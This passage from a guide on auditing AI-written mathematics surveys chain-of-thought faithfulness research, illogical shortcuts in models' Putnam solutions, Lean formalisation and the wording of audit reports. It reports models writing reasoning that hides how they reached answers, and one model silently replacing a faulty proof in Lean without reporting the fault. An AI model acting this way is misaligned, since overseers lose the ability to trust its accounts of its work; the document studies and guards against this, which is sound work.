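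Researchers can test whether a model relies on a step by changing it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In the running example, this would be like removing the ½ from line 3. If the model still answered 82.397, it could not have got that number by following the altered line.

Altering a number or operation in the written steps of Gemma-2-9B, a small model, led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of trials on grade-school word problems. On harder arithmetic problems, altering a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of trials. The model seems to have relied much less on its written steps when the problem was easy. It may have ignored the altered step, or noticed and repaired it. Jia and Mu tried to determine which, but the result depended heavily on how they instructed the AI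 judge.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for signs of the same gap without altering any text. They selected 215 Putnam problems whose answers are hard to guess and collected correct solutions from six models. An AI judge identified the steps that each solution used to reach its answer, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, including whether it contained an obviously invalid deduction and whether the model later acknowledged the error. One of the researchers reviewed every flagged solution by hand. The team calls a confirmed case an "unfaithful illogical shortcut".

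| Model | Correct answers | With a confirmed shortcut | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 114 | 5 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek R1, reasoning model | 172 | 2 | 1.2% |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 | 8.7% |
| QwQ 32B Preview, reasoning model | 115 | 1 | 2.4% |

The paper seems to have swapped the totals for the last two models, because 10/115 is 8.7% and 1/41 is 2.4%. With the totals swapped back, the rate is about 0.9% for QwQ and 20% to 24% for Qwen 72B, for which the paper gives two different totals. Each developer's reasoning model still has the lower rate. There are few confirmed cases, and Arcuschin and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds. All six models are now old.

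In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It correctly answered that only n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried a single set of values, which failed. It then ruled out every n ≥ 2 "after careful examination of the constraints", but the solution contains no such examination. A proof for n ≥ 3 can show that a, b and c must all be even, so any solution could be halved forever, which is impossible for positive integers. The case n = 2 needs a similar argument using divisibility by 3.

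Computer algebra would have found a different mistake in this solution. For n = 1, Claude gave a = 3, b = 2 and c = 2, which makes the left side 12 and the right side 8. Using c = 3 works. With that line corrected, every explicit calculation in the excerpt would support the right conclusion, but the solution would still lack a proof.

### Do these findings overstate the problem?

Some researchers think the evidence against written reasoning is weaker than it sounds. A 2024 post by nostalgebraist, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argues that experiments often test whether an answer depends only on the written text, rather than whether the text describes how the model reached the answer. An accurate explanation can leave things out, as people's explanations do.

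The post also objects to experiments that alter a model's text. In its example, a machine forces a person to say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and the person then has to name the main language of Paris. "French" is an honest answer, but the experimenter would call the person unfaithful because it contradicts the forced words. The same objection applies to Jia and Mu's experiment, because their model could have ignored an altered step that it would never have written itself.

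Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, criticise a test that adds a hint to the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The test counts the reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the model doesn't mention the hint. In their experiments, at least 80% of the changed answers failed this test. But when they sampled 16 explanations per question, one small model mentioned the professor at least once in about 90% of cases, which suggests that many of the single explanations were incomplete rather than unfaithful. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference.

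These objections don't directly apply to the Putnam results, which involved no hints or altered text. But a model might have followed a faulty step and reached the right answer by luck, in which case its written reasoning would be bad mathematics but an accurate record of how it got there. To investigate this, Arcuschin and colleagues showed the models their own solutions in new conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking called 17 of its 21 faulty steps clearly illogical, along with 88 of the other 1,240 steps. Qwen 72B recognised only 3 of its 14 faulty steps. So Claude could usually identify its errors when asked, but this doesn't show that it had noticed them while writing.

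Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that most written reasoning is still faithful, and that it is more useful for identifying unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. A small follow-up supports the first use. They had Claude solve the 13 problems with confirmed shortcuts twice more, and 17 of the 26 new solutions contained a shortcut. Only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer, compared with 8 of the 9 without one.

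## Planning an audit and reporting its result

An auditor who starts with the individual steps can spend an hour confirming the algebra behind an answer that could have been shown to be wrong with one line of code. The following order starts with quick checks of the whole result and leaves slower ones for answers that pass.

1. Fix the claim, using the wording of the question.
2. Run the cheapest check of the whole result.
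3. Map each claim in the derivation to the check that tests it.
4. Test the steps on which most later steps depend.
5. Test a random selection of the other steps.
6. Change a constant, limit or hypothesis and see whether the test now fails.
7. Plant known errors and count how many pass.
8. Rerun everything from the record.

### Fixing the claim

Every check involves a claim, some code and a result. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) point out that reliable software guarantees only that the result is right for the code. The code may not match the claim. Two programs can even agree because whoever wrote the scripts misread the claim the same way both times.

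Their method therefore starts by recording the claim in the author's own words, before any software runs, and listing every reading if the wording is ambiguous. In their worked example, Claude Opus 5.5 had to check the claim that the largest value of xe^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, about 0.36788, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Claude tested both readings instead of choosing the one that would pass. The Wolfram Language (the language of Mathematica) and Lean both disproved the exact reading and proved the rounded one. MATLAB found the value 1/e at x = 1 but could not prove that it was the maximum. Only the author can say which reading was intended.

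The "≈" in line 5 of the running example settles the same question. A number that rounds to 82.397 can be anywhere from 82.3965 up to 82.3975, and the integral, about 82.39723, is in that range.

The numerical check of the whole integral comes next, because it takes one command and detected all seven faulty substitutions in the earlier table. If it fails, the auditor can reject the answer and use the remaining time to find the mistake. If it passes, someone who needs only the value could stop after a second, independent check, but anyone auditing the reasoning has to continue, because errors in the steps can cancel and leave the final value correct.

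### Comparing with known values

The best check of a whole result compares it with a value that someone obtained without the derivation. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) describes two months of work with Claude on problems set by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger and collaborators. Claude supplied the ideas, proofs and code. Padhi, who had taken one university course in multivariable calculus, ran the computations and designed the checks.

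For one problem, Claude built a chain of five reductions, each of which had passed a check against the one before. A 20-line script then compared the whole chain with seven exact values, two of which had not been used to build it, and all seven agreed. This was much stronger evidence than the five separate checks, because two reductions that share a false assumption can agree with each other.

Padhi also tried each new tool on a solved problem before using it on an open one. This exposed a library routine that failed on its own documented examples, and a sign error that had corrupted two days of output. According to Padhi, comparison with an independently known quantity, rather than reading the work, revealed every error in the published list. But the list can't include undetected errors, so it doesn't show how many remain.

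Known values have to cover the range where the result will be used. In Padhi's project, a wrong bound in Claude's code corrupted a sequence only beyond about its 104th term, so the early terms looked right. Another pattern began 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, but the next value was 12 instead of the expected 11.

For the running example, an auditor can get an independent value from a power series. Since e^(x²) = 1 + x² + x⁴/2! + x⁶/3! + …, multiplying by x³ and integrating each term from 0 to 2 gives 4 + 32/3 + 16 + …. The first 18 terms add up to 82.3972. This calculation uses neither the model's substitution nor numerical integration, so it is unlikely to repeat a mistake in either.

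### Mapping claims to checks

A coverage map lists every claim in the derivation, the check that tests it, and the earlier claims it depends on. Claims with no check are listed as untested.

In the method of Eigner and colleagues, whoever builds the checks writes one map, and the auditor later writes another without relying on it. The audit has nine steps:

1. Take the fixed claim.
2. Extract the claims from the source again.
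3. Rebuild the coverage map.
4. Run mechanical checks for common traps.
5. Translate each piece of code back into a plain sentence.
6. Run perturbation tests, which change one item at a time.
7. Compare the new map with the original.
8. Log every mismatch.
9. Propose a verdict for each claim.

The auditor sees only the fixed claim, the source and the final code, so the builders' explanations can't count as evidence. Any disagreement between the two maps needs investigation.

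For computer algebra, the paper warns about reporting instance checks as general results and about hidden choices of branch. Translating the code back into words helps expose both. The paper's example is "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only". Similarly, a pull-back check with a symbol declared positive would become "the code checks the integrand for positive x", which doesn't cover an integral that starts at −1.

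The worked example included a less obvious gap. MATLAB could not directly decide the claim that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n, so Claude's script wrote n as 6k + r and confirmed the claim for each remainder r from 0 to 5, with k left as a symbol. This covers every n because every whole number has one of those six remainders when divided by 6, but that fact appeared in a code comment and MATLAB never tested it. The record therefore marked the translation as only a partial match, although the argument was correct.

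Eigner and colleagues did not run the full audit on this example, and they have not measured how many errors the audit finds. The same AI wrote all three programs, so it could have repeated the same misreading in each.

### Testing what later steps depend on

In the running example, lines 2, 3 and 5 depend on line 1, while only line 5 depends on line 4. An auditor with time for one local check should therefore test the substitution. The pull-back check is the best choice because it tests the new integrand, which the final value depends on.

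The starting equation matters even more, because any error in it carries into every later line, as in Schwartz's project. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong starting equation in a real cosmology paper by changing a formula from relativity, γ² = 1/(1 − v²), to γ² = 1/√(1 − v²), where v is speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Solving the wrong formula for v² gives 1 − 1/γ⁴, and a computer algebra system would confirm that step. But at γ = 2 the resulting speed is 0.968 instead of the correct 0.866.

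Their automated reviewer, Skepthical, has a mathematics module designed to address this problem. One model extracts the paper's main mathematical statements, plans a test for each, and must give a reason for every numbered equation it leaves out. It lists each equation that the paper asserts without derivation as a separate item. A model from another company then checks that the test code matches the paper and compares each asserted equation with its standard form. This comparison relies on the model's knowledge, because no calculation within the paper can show that the paper's starting point is wrong.

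Next, the Wolfram Engine tests the equations, with SymPy as a backup. If an equation contains free symbols, the program also evaluates it at ten random points. A separate program checks the units where they matter. Finally, models combine the results to judge each statement as pass, fail or uncertain, and write a report.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Of the errors, 87 were mathematical, such as a flipped sign or a missing term. The table shows the share of these 87 that each reviewer found. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, used Claude Opus 4.7 in these tests.

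| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 73.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 73.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.5, 471-word prompt | 90.5% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.5, full instructions | 75.6% | 91.1% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence prompt | 19.0% | 24.4% |
| Claude Code, full instructions | 71.4% | 71.1% |

The computer algebra contributed less than Skepthical's score suggests. Its reviews found 31 of the 42 mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers, but the mathematics module's own report identified only 7 of them. Most of the others came from models that read the whole paper without running any algebra. (Claude did this attribution in a single pass, so the split is approximate.)

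Access to tools also made little difference unless the instructions called for them. Claude Code could have written scripts for the astrophysics papers under either prompt, but it wrote none with the one-sentence prompt and wrote and ran 21 with the full instructions. An audit plan should therefore name the checks to run, not just make the software available.

False alarms were common too. On copies of the papers without planted errors, the adjudication rejected 30% of the leading systems' mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of their general objections. The rates for mathematical objections may be unreliable, because Skepthical's own mathematics module judged those objections and it had identified few of the planted errors. Using the 471-word prompt caught the most errors in astrophysics, but 17.1% of all GPT-5.5's objections there were false,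 compared with 3.4% under the full instructions.

After testing the steps that matter most, the auditor should test a random selection of the others, because errors also occur where nobody expects them. The probabilities given earlier help decide how many to test. The auditor should select them after the derivation is final and record the random seed (the number that lets someone else repeat the draw).

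### Changing the claim to test the check

A pass means little if the check would also have passed with a different claim. A perturbation test changes one constant, limit or hypothesis and runs the check again. If the change should make the claim false but the check still passes, the check didn't use that item. The table lists four changes to the running example, each made separately.

| Change | Derivative check | Pull-back check | Limits check | Numerical value of the whole integral |
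|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = x² becomes u = x³ | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| The ½ in the new integral becomes 1 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The upper limit in the question becomes 3 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| x³ in the question becomes x⁵ | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |

No column fails every time, so no single check uses every part of the derivation. The derivative check uses only the definition of u and the model's du line, so it passes even when the question changes.

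The change has to be large enough for the check to detect. If the lower limit in the question became 0.25 instead of 0, the integral would fall by about 0.001, which is within the 0.002% tolerance that ASyMOB uses, so the numerical check would still pass. Other changes leave the claim true, such as replacing a lower limit of 1 with −1 in an integral of x³e^(x²).

Padhi used a similar test for a formula that combined several parts. Omitting one part was expected to change the answers in certain cases. It changed them in exactly those cases, which showed that the part affected the result.

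### Planting known errors

Perturbation tests show what a check uses. To measure how often it gives a false pass, the auditor plants errors in derivations known to be correct, runs the checks and counts the errors that pass. The table reports this count for the seven faulty substitutions from earlier and the derivation in which two errors cancelled.

| Check | False passes among the seven substitutions | Cancelling errors |
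|---|---|---|
| Derivative of u | 7 | Caught |
| Pull-back | 2 | Caught |
| Limits | 5 | Passed |
| Derivative of the final antiderivative | 2 | Passed |
| Numerical value of the whole integral | 0 | Passed |

The numerical check catches more single errors than any other check, but it misses the pair of errors that cancel each other. An audit that also includes the pull-back check catches every error in the table. An auditor should therefore plant some pairs of cancelling errors, which Mohsenvand's tests did not include.

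Seven errors are too few to estimate a check's false-pass rate, the share q of errors it lets through. The check catches n random errors in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so one that misses 35% of errors would still catch all seven about 5% of the time. With 30 errors, a check that misses 10% would catch them all only about 4% of the time, so catching all 30 is reasonable evidence that the false-pass rate is below 10%.

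That estimate applies only to errors like the planted ones, which Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge may differ from errors that occur naturally. Their design is still worth copying. They planted errors at three levels of severity, confirmed that each altered paper still compiled, and kept a clean copy of every paper to measure false alarms. An auditor should likewise run each check on correct derivations, since a check that rejects everything would catch every planted error.

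### Rerunning the audit

Someone other than the auditor should be able to repeat the audit from the record alone. The record therefore needs the code, conditions and outcome of each check, as well as the software version, any random seed and all warnings. Eigner and colleagues also record failed runs, and their system stops with an explanation if a program is unavailable, instead of switching to another method. Without these rules, an auditor could try several tests and report only the one that passed.

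Rerunning a script unchanged reproduces its errors. Padhi estimated one constant as 0.5212860373 from a calculation that seemed to have converged. A new calculation with more terms gave 0.52128605909, so the first estimate was wrong from the eighth significant digit. Padhi trusted the new value because other methods of estimating the limit agreed with it. After an exact rerun, the auditor should repeat any numerical check with different settings, such as more sample points or higher precision.

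### When to use a proof assistant

Lean is worth the extra work when the conditions on a step are complicated, when a claim must hold for every value of a parameter and simplification can't settle it, or when many later results will depend on the answer. For a single definite integral, the earlier checks are usually enough.

Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, includes the substitution rule under *Integration by parts and by substitution*. To apply the textbook version of the theorem, the user must prove both continuity conditions. For u = 1 + 1/x³ on the interval from −1 to 1, the condition on the derivative fails at x = 0, so it can't be proved. Lean would therefore reject this substitution even though it passed the derivative, pull-back and limits checks.

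The user also has to choose the right version of the theorem. According to Mathlib's *Change of variable formulas for integrals in dimension 1*, the versions for functions that both rise and fall require more of the integrand than those for functions that only rise or only fall.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question. For the running example, the statement could be:

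```
theorem running_example :
    (∫ x in (0:ℝ)..2, x^3 * Real.exp (x^2))
      = (3 * Real.exp 4 + 1) / 2
```

A reader can compare the integrand, the limits and the value with the original problem, but some Lean definitions differ from ordinary usage. Mathlib defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0, so Lean accepts a proof that the integral of 1/x from −1 to 1 is 0, although the integral diverges. An auditor should require a separate proof that the integrand is integrable. Eigner and colleagues cover traps of this kind in their mechanical checks. Their example is that Lean assigns 0 as the greatest lower bound of an empty set of real numbers.

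Even when the statement is right, Lean may have checked a different proof from the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a user who gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation. Lean accepted the result, which proves the theorem even though the written proof is wrong.

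A computer algebra system would have found the error at once. The polynomial minus the wrong factorisation is 2 − 2x², which is zero only at x = 1 and x = −1, so a numerical test at just those points would miss the error. An auditor who moves to Lean should therefore keep the quick checks of the written lines.

The same paper found larger differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. For example, one bound in the written version uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem uses five and is therefore weaker. The Lean code proves the main theorem but doesn't confirm every step of the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written argument is wrong. They explain that when a model keeps revising its Lean code until Lean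 accepts it, the process favors replacing a faulty argument over reporting the fault.

### Formalising one step at a time

A less ambitious approach is to translate each step into Lean separately. In *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote a Lean statement for each step that needed checking, and a smaller model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, tried up to 16 times to prove it. Each step received one of four labels: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved.

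The researchers applied this to solutions that Llama 3.1 wrote for 500 competition-style problems. Of 43,652 steps, 30,809 (70.6%, though the paper gives 72.2%) became valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 25,017 of them. Of the proved steps, 10,838 (43%) came from solutions with wrong final answers. Solutions with correct answers contributed about 51% of all steps, 56.7% of proved steps and 40.4% of unproved steps, so a proved step is only weak evidence that the final answer is correct.

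Some of the Lean statements also don't match their steps. GPT-4o-mini judged 80.9% of them well aligned and 18.6% poorly aligned. In one example from the paper's prompt, ax + 3 equals x − 5 at x = 2, so a = −3. The printed Lean statement for this step assumes x = 3, which would make a equal to −5/3, so the statement is false.

In another example, Liu and colleagues report an instance check as a general result. The written step is the rule that a number is divisible by 3 if the sum of its digits is, but the Lean theorem they present as confirming it covers only numbers of the form 21420 + N. The problem concerns the six-digit number 21420N, in which N is the last digit, so the theorem should have used 214200 + N. Lean accepts the theorem anyway, because 21420 and 214200 are both divisible by 3.

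The labels were still useful for choosing between solutions. On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 got 49.1% right with a single attempt. Choosing from five attempts raised this to 58.1% with the best existing scoring model, and to 60.0% when the researchers combined that kind of score with the Lean labels. The Lean checks needed about four to eight times as many model queries as the scoring model. Newer models are much better at writing Lean than the old ones in this experiment, but the auditor still has to compare each Lean statement with the step it represents.

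### Choosing the words

An audit report should use words that match the evidence. Eigner and colleagues reserve "proved" for a general proof or an exact certificate that software can check. They use "checked on examples" for an instance check and "numerically supported" for decimal calculations.

Padhi uses "proved" for a complete mathematical argument, "machine-verified" for an identity confirmed symbolically or by exact arithmetic over a stated range, and "supported" for a pattern seen in data. "Machine-verified" could therefore describe either an identity confirmed for all n or one tested only up to n = 8. Eigner and colleagues' wording distinguishes these cases, so it is better for audits of computer algebra.

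The report also needs to show whether the check matched the claim. Eigner and colleagues use five verdicts for this, and the auditor reports the worst one that applies. The table lists them from worst to best, with examples based on the integral of x³e^(x²).

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement changed | The check answered a different question | The script integrated xe^(x²) |
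| Undecided | The auditor can't establish that the check matches the claim | The answer was "= 82.397", which could be exact or rounded |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed, and the auditor lists the gaps | The difference did not simplify to zero |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument | SymPy found the same exact value without the model's substitution |
| Faithful | The checks found no difference from the claim | The checks confirmed the model's own substitution, limits and antiderivative |

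None of the five means that the claim is false. The method separately marks each test's result as confirmed, refuted, inconclusive or an error. An audit report should include both, because a faithful test can refute a claim and an unfaithful one can appear to confirm it.

### An audit record for the running example

The problem is to integrate x³e^(x²) from x = 0 to x = 2, and the model's answer is ½(3e⁴ + 1) ≈ 82.397. The auditor takes the integrand and limits from the problem and treats 82.397 as rounded.

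| Claim | Test | Assumptions | Outcome | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The integral is about 82.397 | Numerical integration in SymPy | The integrand is continuous from 0 to 2 | Numerically supported: 82.3972250 | The exact value and the steps |
| du = 2x dx | Differentiate x² | x is real | Proved | The integrand and limits |
| The new integrand is ½ue^u | Pull-back check | x is real and u = x² | Proved for all real x | The limits |
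| The new limits are 0 and 4 | Plug 0 and 2 into x² | The original limits match the question | Proved | The integrand |
| The substitution rule applies | Auditor's inspection of 2x and ½ue^u | Both are continuous everywhere | Conditions hold | No software tested this |
| An antiderivative of ue^u is (u − 1)e^u | Differentiate and subtract ue^u | u is real | Proved | The factor ½ and the limits |
| The exact value is ½(3e⁴ + 1) | Plug 4 and 0 into the antiderivative, subtract and halve | The five claims above | Proved | Whether the model used these steps |

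The scripts, software version and full output belong with the table. The summary could read: "The checks proved that the integral equals ½(3e⁴ + 1), using the substitution the model wrote. They did not test whether the model used these steps to find its answer." The verdict is "faithful" because the checks tested the model's own argument.

If the auditor had only differentiated x² and found 2x, the summary should read "Derivative of u confirmed; integral not checked." Eigner and colleagues would class "verified" here as at least a major deviation, because it overstates what the audit covered.
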